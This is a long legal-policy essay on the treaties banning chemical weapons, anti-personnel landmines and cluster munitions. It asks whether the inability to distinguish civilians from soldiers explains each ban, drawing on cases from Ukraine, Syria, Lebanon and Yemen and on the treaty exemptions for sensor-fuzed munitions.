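The Chemical Weapons Convention, which had 193 parties as of July 2024, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It counts a toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a purpose the treaty permits, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds only types and quantities that suit that purpose. This lets a waterworks keep chlorine but forbids an army to fill bombs with it. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The Trench traces it to League of Nations experts, who first set it out in full in a draft disarmament treaty of the 1930s.

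This definition does not depend on where the chemical goes or whom it reaches. Suppose a sniper fires a dart carrying a drop of nerve agent at an enemy sentry on a hillside, with no one else for miles, and the dart hits only the sentry. The shot satisfies distinction because it passes both the aiming test and the effects test, and it satisfies proportionality because there are no civilians to harm. The sniper has still broken the Convention, and would also have broken the older rule against poison, although shooting the sentry with an ordinary bullet would have been lawful.

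Tear gas is harder than the dart to dismiss as a harmless case that the treaty happens to catch, because the drafters dealt with it expressly. The Convention forbids the use of riot-control agents, chemicals whose irritating effects soon wear off, "as a method of warfare", but allows the police to use them. Police may therefore release tear gas into a crowd that includes bystanders and journalists, but an army may not release it into a trench that holds only enemy soldiers. The two rules are consistent, since the law of war does not apply to ordinary policing, but a ban based on failure to discriminate is unlikely to have separated permitted from forbidden uses in this way. A more usual explanation is that using tear gas in war risks escalation, because soldiers under a cloud of gas cannot immediately tell whether it is lethal, and their side may reply with something worse.

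### Tear gas in Ukraine

Precise use of a banned chemical has become a practical question. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Convention, has reported three times, once in 2024 and twice in 2025, that its designated laboratories found CS, a common tear gas, in samples Ukraine collected at the front. For the second report, the laboratories tested grenades from dugouts at an observation post and a resting position and found CS or related compounds in all of them (OPCW, 2025). The third report covered seven samples, including the remains of a drone, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*.

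None of these reports identified who had used the gas, but Ukraine's own investigation, circulated in November 2026, did. *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) summarises the investigation's central case, in which a small commercial drone dropped a Russian-made RG-Vo grenade containing CS onto a border guards' observation post near the village of Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region, on 20 September 2024. On 19 November 2026, Ukrainian prosecutors named a Russian regimental commander, Colonel Petr Popov, as a suspect. They allege that troops under his orders dropped at least seven such grenades in the area between September 2024 and January 2025.

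Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, reports the Russian envoy's claim that the 79-page document relies on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. The chemistry is not seriously in doubt, but the attribution is weaker because it comes from one of the warring parties. However, the OPCW's staff found that the investigators had handled evidence in line with the organisation's standards. According to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*, a Russian battalion commander claimed in May 2023 to have dropped grenades containing chemical agents on Ukrainian soldiers.

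The Illinka grenade resembles the sniper's dart. If Ukraine's account is right, the drone's operator put a small amount of irritant into a position that only soldiers occupied. In a joint statement on 25 November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the European Union demanded that Russia stop using tear gas in battle. As reported in Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot* (2026), their complaint did not depend on harm to civilians. The report, from Reuters, also describes Western intelligence findings that Russian forces use the gas to drive soldiers out of trenches and then shoot them in the open.

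Ukraine says that since 2022 it has documented more than 14,000 cases of Russian forces using munitions with riot-control agents or other toxic chemicals. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) reports that soldiers needed medical attention in about 3,000 of them. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, but the Kremlin denies this. The OPCW's laboratories have tested samples from only a few incidents, so the larger totals are still Ukraine's own figures.

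### The argument that only a total ban works

A defender of the argument from precedent can concede that gas has discriminate uses and still argue that states banned its use against soldiers because no narrower rule would have protected civilians. An army allowed to keep gas shells for desert battles would also have them when it besieged a city, and an inspector who found a shell could not tell which target it was for.

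Greenwood considers a ban with verification far more effective than a simple prohibition on use, and there is considerable historical support for this view. The Geneva Protocol let states keep their stocks, and Iraq, which was a party to it, used gas against Iranian troops in the 1980s and on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, where it killed thousands of civilians. The Chemical Weapons Convention banned possession as well and required declarations and inspections. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared.

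A total ban still has to be enforced. The Biological Weapons Convention has no system of inspections, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have created one. The Soviet Union joined the Convention at the start and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stocks, but OPCW investigators have blamed its air force for several later attacks, including one in 2018 in which a chlorine cylinder hit an apartment building in Douma and killed 43 people. At the OPCW in March 2026, Ukraine (2026) welcomed the investigators' fifth report, on an attack at Kafr Zeita. Inspectors could not have removed all the chlorine from Syria because it has so many civilian uses.

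Where the argument holds, it replaces the claim that gas cannot discriminate with the claim that armies will not reliably use it discriminately, even though they could, and that outsiders cannot police the difference. That is a reasonable basis for a treaty, but it has to be shown separately for each weapon, with evidence about how armies behave and what inspectors can verify. It also does little to explain the rule on tear gas. Every party to the Convention may keep CS for its police, so the rule restricts only how states use a chemical they lawfully hold. Inspecting stocks could not have prevented a soldier from having the grenade at Illinka.

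## Why anti-personnel landmines were banned

In the treaties on gas and germs, states gave few reasons specific to civilians. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 begins with the "innocent and defenceless civilians" whom anti-personnel mines kill or maim, and it cites the principle of distinguishing civilians from combatants as one basis for the ban. It is therefore a much better precedent for the argument. But states banned some mines that soldiers could use in keeping with that principle, and left other mines lawful, though they fail to distinguish in much the same way.

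### The victim supplies the trigger

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that a person sets off. The simplest kind lies just under the soil, and a few kilograms of pressure on its top plate will detonate it. Others have a tripwire, and some jump to about waist height before they burst and throw fragments in every direction. Lawyers call these mines victim-activated because the person they harm sets them off.

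Either a soldier or the victim can set off the American Claymore mine, a curved plate that stands above ground and fires about 700 steel balls in one direction. A soldier can connect it to a hand-held switch, watch a path, and fire when an enemy patrol appears. The soldier can also stretch a tripwire across the path and leave, but then nobody checks who is coming before the mine explodes.

Suppose a patrol buries twenty mines in May across a track below its hilltop post. The villagers have fled and only enemy soldiers use the track, so it is reasonable to lay the mines there. In August the front moves, and the unit that holds the minefield map moves with it. The following spring a farmer comes home and walks up the track. The mines still work as they did in May, although the facts that justified laying them there have all changed.

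Whether the twenty mines pass the aiming test depends on what counts as their target. The patrol directed them at a piece of ground, which can be a military objective because of its location, but not at any particular person, and a farmer's step sets off a pressure plate just as a soldier's does. The mines do worse on the effects test, because they stay dangerous for longer than anyone can predict who will use the track.

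A mine cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, but people can partly make up for this by controlling who reaches it. If guards watch a fenced minefield on a closed border day and night, almost anyone who steps on a mine will be an intruder, and in wartime probably a soldier. This may be why the ICRC's study of customary law found only a duty to take particular care to minimise the indiscriminate effects of anti-personnel mines, and not a duty on all states to give them up. The earlier treaties took the same approach, regulating how armed forces laid mines and how long the mines stayed active.

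### Fences and timers

The first rules concerned the sea. Both navies in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 laid contact mines, and many drifted away. China, which had been neutral, told a peace conference in The Hague in 1907 that these mines had killed 500 to 600 of its people on fishing boats and coastal vessels. The conference adopted a convention with three main prohibitions on mines:

- no unanchored mines, unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them;
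- no anchored mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose from their moorings;
- no mines off an enemy's coasts and ports with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping.

The last rule was easy to evade, since a navy could always claim it also hoped to hit a warship. The other two were better designed because they required the mine itself to become harmless once the user lost control of it.

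No treaty dealt specifically with land mines until 1980, when states adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Protocol II prohibited placing mines indiscriminately. In towns where no ground fighting was under way or imminent, soldiers could lay mines by hand only if they put them on or close to a military objective under enemy control, or protected civilians with measures such as signs, sentries, warnings or fences. Armed forces could scatter mines from aircraft or artillery only over areas that contained military objectives, and they had to record the mines' location accurately or fit each mine with a mechanism to neutralise it.

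The protocol did not apply to ordinary civil wars, in which governments and rebels were laying large numbers of mines. It also permitted plastic mines that metal detectors could barely find.

States amended the protocol in May 1996 to close both gaps. The amended version covers civil wars and prohibits anti-personnel mines that common detection equipment cannot find. Anti-personnel mines laid by hand must switch themselves off unless they are in a marked area that soldiers monitor, with a fence or similar barrier to keep civilians out. Armies must normally clear such an area before abandoning it. Scattered anti-personnel mines must always switch themselves off, because nobody can fence a minefield that a rocket laid in a few minutes behind enemy lines.

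The amended protocol requires two mechanisms to limit how long a mine works. The first is self-destruction, and at least 90 per cent of mines must blow themselves up this way within 30 days. The backup is self-deactivation, which happens when a part the mine needs, usually a battery, runs out. Together, the mechanisms must leave no more than one mine in a thousand working after 120 days. In a field of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could be unexploded after a month, and up to ten could still work after four months. States could delay meeting these standards for nine years.

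### The reasons for a total ban

Campaigners wanted a ban without exceptions, which they could not get in the CCW because any state there could block a decision. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later to sign a finished treaty. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes this as a decision to bypass the UN's consensus-based process. According to a copy of the treaty with an introductory note at lagen.nu, 89 states adopted the text in Oslo on 18 September 1997, and 122 signed it in Ottawa that December.

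The *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, as reproduced by the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS), forbids its parties to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". Parties must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, although they can ask for more time to clear it.

The preamble to the 1997 Mine Ban Convention names three principles of international humanitarian law: the right of warring parties to choose their weapons "is not unlimited", they may not use weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and "a distinction must be made between civilians and combatants". It also mentions harms that none of the three covers, such as blocked economic development and refugees who cannot go home.

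Distinction was therefore one stated reason for the ban. Another was the rule against superfluous injury, which protects soldiers and would have been a reason to object to anti-personnel mines even if no civilian had ever stepped on one. A buried blast mine typically destroys the foot or leg and drives soil and bone fragments up into the remaining limb, so surgeons have to operate repeatedly. The treaty's preamble does not describe mines as indiscriminate by nature, and states could agree to the ban without agreeing that every earlier use of a mine had been illegal.

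According to the ICRC's 2025 position paper on autonomous weapons, states first tried restrictions and precautions on anti-personnel mines, and turned to a ban only after an "overwhelming majority" of them found this approach insufficient. That is right about the 1980 protocol, but the amended version, with its stricter rules on fences and timers, did not enter into force until December 1998, a year after states had signed the ban. They signed before they could see whether the stricter rules would fail, either because they expected them to or because they were unwilling to wait.

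A 1996 ICRC study of the military usefulness of anti-personnel mines, *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, gave some support to the case for banning them. Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, examined the use of mines in 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome. Armies had seldom marked, mapped and guarded their minefields as their own doctrine required, because doing so in combat was slow, expensive and dangerous. A group of military officers endorsed the conclusion that the mines' humanitarian harm far outweighed their limited military value.

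The finding about marking and mapping is the more useful of the two because it concerns how soldiers behave. It suggests that a law that relied on fencing minefields would fail in the wars where civilians most needed it. Whether mines decide wars is too demanding a test, because very few individual weapons do, and a minefield that delays an attack for six hours may be well worth laying. The war in Ukraine has since strengthened the case for mines. Dense Russian minefields, mostly anti-vehicle mines with anti-personnel mines among them, helped to stop Ukraine's offensive in the summer of 2023.

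There is extensive evidence that landmines harm civilians. The 2026 edition of *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly count published by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) gives this as the highest annual total since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports at least 1,955 deaths. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that about 84 per cent of the casualties were civilians, and half of those were children. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) reports that civilians made up 90 per cent of the 6,279 casualties in 2024.

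These totals are an imprecise measure of the harm from anti-personnel mines because they include casualties from anti-vehicle mines and explosives left over from fighting, such as unexploded shells. Armies rarely publish their own losses to mines, so the true civilian share is probably lower than reported. But the breakdown by country is good evidence of how long the danger lasts. Casualties in Syria rose by more than half to 1,602 in 2025, as families returned home after the Assad government fell. Only Myanmar had more casualties, with 1,891, and both sides in its civil war are laying new mines.

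### Mines that switch themselves off

Because persistence does so much of the damage, the United States argued throughout the 1990s that mines that stop working after a few hours or days would solve the problem. American forces had "smart" mines that they could set to destroy themselves after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. If a mine failed to destroy itself, its battery would run down. "Dumb" mines, which stay active indefinitely, were the ones that kept farmers out of their fields. Banning only dumb mines would have prevented most of the harm after wars while leaving armies a useful weapon.

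At the Oslo conference, American negotiators sought an exception for Korea, where minefields help to defend the South, and the option of delaying some obligations for nine years. They also wanted to keep their mixed systems, which scatter anti-tank mines together with self-destructing anti-personnel mines. The anti-personnel mines stop enemy soldiers from removing the anti-tank mines by hand. The other states would not agree. The United States withdrew its proposals on 17 September, and President Bill Clinton announced that it would not sign the treaty.

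One reason to refuse was that a smart mine, while active, is no better than a dumb one at distinguishing a child from a soldier, and refugees may cross a new minefield within hours of its being laid. Another was that the timers sometimes fail. The United States scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, and Congress's auditors later reported that a contractor clearing part of Kuwait had found far more duds than the Pentagon's tests predicted. A mine with a dead battery will probably not explode underfoot, but a deminer cannot see that the battery is dead and has to treat the mine as live, and farmers have to stay off the land until it is cleared.

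In its 1996 study, the ICRC also warned that armies with scatterable mines might lay many more than before, all of them unmarked, because a launcher can scatter hundreds in minutes while soldiers bury mines one at a time. An exception for smart mines was also a political problem because it would have let rich countries keep their mines while poor ones gave up the only kind they could afford, and probably few of the poor countries would have signed.

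None of this proves that a smart mine is indiscriminate by nature. An army might scatter mines with four-hour timers in front of a tank column advancing through an empty desert. The area is military, civilians are far away, and nearly all the mines will be gone by nightfall. That attack could pass both tests. Under the normal-use standard, a smart mine that an army kept for such battles would probably be lawful, but the Convention bans it anyway.

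Supporters of the ban can also use the argument made about gas, that only a total ban is workable. The argument is quite persuasive for mines, because an observer who finds a smart mine cannot easily check how its timer was set. Under a total ban, possessing a mine is enough to prove a violation, except for the few that states may keep for training in mine clearance. Still, a perfectly reliable timer would weaken the argument considerably.

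### Why anti-vehicle mines stayed lawful

The Convention covers only mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Mines designed for vehicles remain lawful, subject to the CCW rules and the general law of war. Most need well over 100 kilograms of pressure, so a person can usually walk across one unharmed, but a bus, tractor or ambulance will set it off as readily as an armoured vehicle.

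The ICRC explains the difference as part of a wider pattern in which states protect people more strictly than objects. It writes that states regulated landmines out of concern that they would be indiscriminate when used against persons. This explanation fits the text but does not fully answer the objection, because an anti-vehicle mine can also kill the people in a bus. An anti-vehicle mine on a road that civilians use has the same basic fault as a mine on a footpath, since the victim sets it off and the fuze measures only weight.

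The better explanation is that states weighed each kind of mine's harm to civilians against its military benefit, and banned only anti-personnel mines. Anti-vehicle mines hurt fewer civilians because most people in poor farming areas travel on foot, and armies value these mines more because they stop tanks. If inability to discriminate had been sufficient for a ban, states should have banned both kinds.

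The boundary between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines took careful drafting. Anti-vehicle mines often have an anti-handling device, a second fuze that explodes if somebody tries to lift or disarm them. This device can kill people, but under the Convention, having one does not make an anti-vehicle mine an anti-personnel mine. The device must activate when someone tries to tamper with the mine "or otherwise intentionally disturb" it, which excludes a fuze so sensitive that a passer-by could set it off by accident. It must also be part of the mine, attached or linked to it, or placed under it, so the separate anti-personnel mines in the American mixed systems do not qualify. States still disagree about anti-vehicle mines with tripwires or tilt rods, which a person can trigger by walking into them.

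The CCW's 1996 definition covered only mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. The drafters in Oslo dropped "primarily" so that a state could not keep an anti-personnel mine by assigning it another main purpose.

### Whether the ban covers an armed robot

The ICRC counts victim-activated mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, which a soldier activates by laying and arming them. A Claymore mine fired with a hand-held switch is not autonomous, because a person decides when to detonate it.

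Nobody is present to judge the attack when a victim sets off a mine, so the judgement has to come earlier. The ICRC notes that in the amended CCW protocol, several rules of the kind that usually govern attacks apply from the moment soldiers place the mine. It argues that an attack with any autonomous weapon should likewise begin at activation, and that the user must then consider everyone who might trigger a strike while the weapon remains active. For a mine with no timer, that could be decades, longer than any soldier can foresee.

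If a mine is a simple autonomous weapon, the Convention might already ban some more advanced ones. One possible example is Sentry Tech, the remote-controlled gun that guards a defended site, if its makers let it fire by itself at any person who approached. It would then work in practice like a mine with a very long range. It would stand in one place, the victim would trigger it, and it might detect only that something warm was moving.

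Even so, the gun probably falls outside the ban. The Convention defines a mine as a "munition" designed to be placed on or near a surface and "to be exploded" by a person or vehicle. The gun sits on the ground but does not explode, and its bullets, though munitions, are not designed to be placed there. Because lawyers read treaties in the light of their purpose, an advocate could argue that states meant to stop unattended devices from killing whoever comes near. But the advocate would have to ignore the word "exploded", and governments that own such guns are unlikely to accept the argument.

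If the same camera and software set off a Claymore instead, the device is an anti-personnel mine, because it is a munition on the ground and a person's presence explodes it. This would be true even if the software could recognise enemy uniforms and never made a mistake, because the Convention has no exception for mines that can tell soldiers from civilians. Every fuze turns a person's presence into some kind of signal, and a more complicated signal should not change the result, though the manufacturer might argue that the software's analysis explodes the charge rather than the person's presence.

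Whether a small drone that lands beside a path and waits counts as an anti-personnel mine depends on what detonates it. It is not a mine if an operator watches through its camera and sets it off, but it fits the definition well if its designers meant it to sit on the ground and explode when somebody walks past, even though it arrived by air.

The Convention clearly covers the POM-3, a Russian mine that Ukrainian deminers found in the Kharkiv region in 2022. A rocket scatters the mines, and each one comes down by parachute and stands itself upright. When its seismic sensor detects approaching footsteps, the mine throws up a charge that bursts in the air, without anyone having touched it. The mine reportedly can distinguish footsteps from other vibrations, and it destroys itself after a set time. Neither feature exempts it, because the ban covers mines set off by a person's proximity, including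 their footsteps, and makes no exception for mines that self-destruct. Russia never joined the Convention and is not bound by it. It is a party to the amended CCW protocol, which allows scattered mines that are detectable and have reliable timers and backups, so the POM-3's design may be lawful for Russia.

The Convention therefore bans an explosive device even if it distinguishes perfectly between soldiers and civilians, but it probably does not ban a sentry gun that cannot distinguish between them at all. The general rules on distinction would still apply to the gun. The amended protocol's restrictions on booby-traps might also apply if somebody hid the gun in an apparently harmless object, because they cover any device that kills unexpectedly when a person approaches such an object.

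### The states that left

Five countries near Russia have left the Convention. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The Convention still has 162 parties, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have never joined.

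In their March 2025 *Statement by the Estonian Latvian Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*, published by the Polish Ministry of National Defence, the ministers justified withdrawing from the Ottawa landmine treaty by writing that military threats to the NATO states bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased" and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in weapons. Finland also cited the worsening security situation, according to Ukrinform's *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty* (2026). Brussels Signal (2025) reported that Lithuania would start producing mines in 2026 in cooperation with Finland, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Finland and Poland plan to produce millions.

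The ministers argued that their countries needed mines, not that mines had become better at distinguishing soldiers from civilians. They also promised to keep respecting IHL, including its protection of civilians. That promise makes sense only if an army can use anti-personnel mines lawfully. If the mines were indiscriminate by nature, customary law would forbid them with or without the treaty, and these countries would gain nothing by withdrawing. All five remain parties to the amended CCW protocol, so they still have to fence and monitor their minefields or use mines that switch themselves off.

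Russia's neighbours had given up mines without waiting for Russia to do the same. The mine-clearance charity MAG acknowledged that they had legitimate fears, but regretted their withdrawal from the treaty and asked them to keep to its norms. The ICRC sees a more general obstacle: military powers are reluctant to give up mines before their potential adversaries do.

Ukraine is in a more difficult legal position. A state's withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but if the state is then in an armed conflict, it remains bound until the conflict ends. So in 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the Convention for the duration of the war. Its foreign ministry, quoted in Global Rift, says Russia's mass use of mines has given "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Landmine Monitor (2025) calls the suspension unlawful under the treaty. That seems correct, since the ban applies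 "under any circumstances" and the withdrawal clause specifically deals with war, which leaves no obvious room for a wartime suspension. The 2026 edition found that Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines. About 132,000 square kilometres of Ukraine's territory, more than a fifth of the country, may contain mines or other unexploded ordnance.

The United States has changed its policy on anti-personnel mines with almost every president. Barack Obama limited their use to the defence of Korea in 2014, Donald Trump allowed self-destructing ones anywhere in 2020, and Joe Biden restored the Korean limit in 2022. But in November 2024 Biden approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, although the Convention barred Ukraine from acquiring them. American officials defended the decision with the old argument for smart mines, stressing that these need a battery and become inert when it runs out.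 According to press reports, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth revoked the 2022 policy in December 2025 and ordered a new one without the geographical limit.

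## Why cluster munitions were banned, and which were exempted

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in Dublin on 30 May 2008, fits the argument from precedent better than the treaties on gas, germs or mines. Its preamble cites the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants and to attack only military objectives. Unlike the Mine Ban Convention, it does not also cite the rule against causing soldiers superfluous injury. But the drafters exempted a small group of weapons that scatter explosives, on conditions that include the ability to find targets without human help.

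### Harm during the attack and afterwards

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell, rocket or missile that opens in the air and releases smaller explosives called submunitions. The people who fire it choose the target area but can't control where each submunition lands. According to Human Rights Watch, a typical volley of six American M26 rockets releases 3,864 submunitions over an area with a radius of one kilometre, or about three square kilometres.

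Such a volley, like the Orkan rockets fired at Zagreb, may pass the aiming test against troops in open country but fail it in a town. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that cluster munitions cannot distinguish between civilians and combatants because of their wide area effect, though it adds "especially when they are used in populated areas".

The other harm comes from submunitions that do not explode. A dud can go off when a child picks it up or a farmer hits it with a plough, so it acts like a landmine, although it was not designed to be set off by its victim. In tests, between 5 and 23 per cent of the M26's submunitions failed, which would mean between 193 and 889 duds in the volley of 3,864. Even a failure rate of 1 per cent would leave 39. Duds stay dangerous until somebody clears them, so this harm comes from the weapon's effects rather than its aim. Laos still records casualties more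 than 50 years after the bombing there stopped.

Cluster munitions can leave far more duds than weapons with a single warhead, even at the same failure rate. *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), by the charity Norwegian People's Aid, responds to the defence that all ammunition leaves some duds by comparing two versions of ATACMS, an American missile. If 10 per cent of warheads or submunitions failed, 500 missiles with a single warhead each would leave 50 duds, while 500 with 950 submunitions each would leave 47,500. Small duds also tend to lie on the surface, where people handle them, whereas large warheads often end up buried.

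Unexploded submunitions also endanger the army that fired them. They killed at least 25 American military personnel in the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021).

### Failure rates in tests and in war

Before the Dublin conference, several governments, including Britain's, wanted to ban only the less reliable cluster munitions. Some proposed exempting any submunition with a self-destruct mechanism, and others suggested a maximum failure rate, such as 1 per cent. Their model was the M85, an Israeli submunition with a fuze that should fire on impact and a backup that should destroy the submunition if the fuze fails. Each M85 weighs 292 grams, and one type of artillery shell carries 49 of them.

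Many states that owned M85s put the weapon's failure rate below 1 per cent, and British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed 0.74 per cent. To check such figures, King, Dullum and Østern examined places in southern Lebanon that Israel had shelled in 2006 for *M85* (2007). At the three sites with enough evidence to calculate a failure rate, it was at least 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent.

The sample was not random. Clearance teams had reported these sites because they contained duds, so a site where every M85 had exploded would never have entered the study. The Norwegian government, which was leading the campaign for a treaty, also paid for the research. But the researchers left out shells that had hit the ground unopened or opened too low, which lowered their figures. At one site this excluded 43 duds from three shells. At another site they found at least 20 duds within a square of 50 by 50 metres.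 At a failure rate of 1 per cent, that would have taken about 40 shells, and there were no traces of such a bombardment. The average failure rate across Lebanon may have been below 10 per cent, but the claim of 1 per cent is not credible.

Britain had fired 102,802 M85s in Iraq. At the assumed failure rate of 0.74 per cent, about 760 would have been duds. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked there remembered finding two or three duds per shell, and sometimes four, which would mean between 4,000 and 8,000 in total. This estimate rests on one person's recollection, though staff of a Danish clearance charity also reported finding significant numbers of duds.

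The self-destruct mechanism was of limited help because it depended on the same arming process as the main fuze. A submunition has to arm itself after leaving the shell, and if a collision or a fragment from a neighbour damages it before it has armed, neither mechanism can work. Tests tend to miss this problem because they usually take place on hard ground, where the impact fuze nearly always fires and the backup is rarely needed.

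The gap between official and field estimates of failure rates is at least as wide for older American submunitions. When the United States began sending cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023, the Pentagon put their failure rate at no more than 2.35 per cent. Norwegian People's Aid, in *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, estimates a rate of at least 20 per cent for the M42 and M46 submunitions, based on its clearance work elsewhere. This estimate is rough, and clearance workers mostly see the places where submunitions failed to explode, but the M85 study makes it more plausible than the official number.

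### The civilian share of casualties

*Cluster Munition Monitor 2026*, an annual survey by the Cluster Munition Coalition, a campaign group, counted at least 1,063 people killed or injured in 2025, one of its highest totals. Civilians made up 87 per cent of the casualties whose status was known. Attacks caused 946 of the casualties, and duds left from earlier attacks caused 117 (Mines Action Canada, 2026). At least 927 of the casualties were in Ukraine.

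As with landmines, the true civilian share is probably lower. The previous year's survey included only civilian casualties because its researchers left soldiers out due to unreliable reporting (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2025).

Almost nine in ten of the casualties recorded in 2025 came from attacks, and even a perfect self-destruct mechanism would have prevented none of them. The proportion is lower in years with fewer attacks, when more of the casualties come from duds left from earlier attacks. Still, a treaty that dealt only with failure rates would not have addressed most of the present harm.

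### What the convention bans and what it exempts

States that join the convention agree never to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions "under any circumstances". They have eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, and these deadlines can be extended. So far 42 states have destroyed all the stocks they declared, which held 179 million submunitions.

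The ban covers conventional munitions designed to release explosive submunitions that weigh less than 20 kilograms each. Article 2(2)(c) then takes some weapons out of the definition. A munition is not a cluster munition if, in order to avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions", it meets five conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
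- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage "a single target object";
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The M85 shell meets none of the five criteria. It carries 49 submunitions, each weighing less than a third of a kilogram, that explode wherever they land. Their backup mechanism is a burning delay with no electronics.

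BONUS, a Swedish-made artillery shell, is the kind of weapon the drafters had in mind. It releases two submunitions that scan the ground in a narrowing spiral as they fall. Jenzen-Jones explains that on the newer version a laser measures an object's three-dimensional shape and an infrared sensor measures its heat, and the warhead fires only if both match a stored target profile. If two tanks stood at opposite ends of a field, an M85 shell would scatter 49 explosions over the field and might miss both tanks, while a BONUS shell could hit each tank once without striking the rest of the field.

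The ability to select a target without a person helps a weapon qualify for this exemption. The exemption's phrase "detect and engage" is close to the "select and engage" of the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, and the ICRC counts sensor-fuzed munitions as autonomous. A BONUS shell would lose its exemption if the manufacturer removed the sensors from its submunitions so that they exploded on contact with the ground.

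The drafters compared sensor-fuzed submunitions with ordinary ones, which do not select targets, rather than with a soldier who picks out each vehicle. They also did not trust the sensors alone to protect civilians. The limit on numbers restricts how many strikes one munition can make, and the two electronic features restrict how long it stays dangerous. The ICRC therefore treats these conditions as a possible model for limits on autonomous weapons, which is very different from calling for a total ban.

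The condition on targeting also covers only what the submunition is designed to do, and sets no standard of accuracy. It does not require the "target object" to be military, or the sensors to tell a tank from a bus. Jenzen-Jones writes that newer models are better at separating military from civilian vehicles, but that older ones still in service have only a limited ability to do so. An exempt munition could therefore hit a civilian lorry. The general rules still determine whether a particular attack is lawful, and an officer who fires BONUS at a road full of refugees cannot use the exemption as a defence.

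### Whether a "target object" can be a person

The ICRC reads the word "object" as excluding people, citing legal commentators who take the phrase to refer to weapons against vehicles and equipment. On that reading, a shell with nine heavy submunitions that each searched for one soldier would still be a banned cluster munition, even if it met every other condition for exemption.

The text does not explicitly say that a "target object" cannot be a person, but that is a good reading of it. IHL regularly uses "objects" for things and separate words for people, as in "civilians and civilian objects". The drafters were also negotiating about weapons that attack armoured vehicles, and had no reason to exempt weapons that target individual people. A government that wanted such a weapon could reply that "target object" is a technical term for whatever the sensor detects.

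The question has some practical importance because armies have shown interest in newer cluster shells for use against people. Jenzen-Jones reports that the United States briefly considered the Israeli M999 before its maker discontinued it in 2019.

Even under the ICRC's interpretation, the exemption does not protect people near the target. Some sensor-fuzed warheads fire several slugs or fragments at once, which makes them more effective against soldiers and unarmoured vehicles near the target.

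### The CBU-105 in Yemen

The CBU-105, an American bomb that releases 40 target-seeking warheads called skeets, works on the same principle as BONUS but is not exempt. According to Jenzen-Jones, it holds ten canisters of four skeets each, and each skeet weighs 3.4 kilograms. The exemption allows at most nine submunitions, and each must weigh more than four kilograms. The skeets count as the submunitions, rather than the 29-kilogram canisters, because the convention defines an explosive submunition as something that works by detonating an explosive charge. Even if the canisters counted instead, there would be one too many. Human Rights Watch (2015) also treats the bomb as banned.

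The skeets meet the other three conditions, at least on paper, because they have sensors to find a single vehicle and electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. The CBU-105 is therefore illegal and the BONUS lawful because of the number and weight of their submunitions, not because of any difference in their ability to recognise a target.

The World (2015) describes three safeguards meant to keep Textron's skeet from becoming a live dud if it finds no target. The skeet deactivates within eight seconds of launch, detonates about 50 feet above the ground, or switches itself off after landing. The United States permits exports only of cluster munitions that leave no more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded, and in 2011 its export agency called the skeet the only submunition that complied.

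American forces had used the bomb in Iraq in 2003 with apparent success. An air controller who requested 16 of them near Kirkuk said they destroyed more than the same number of guided or unguided bombs could have. His account appeared in Textron's publicity, but the target was a four-kilometre ridge with armoured vehicles, guns and troops on it, the kind of target the bomb was built for.

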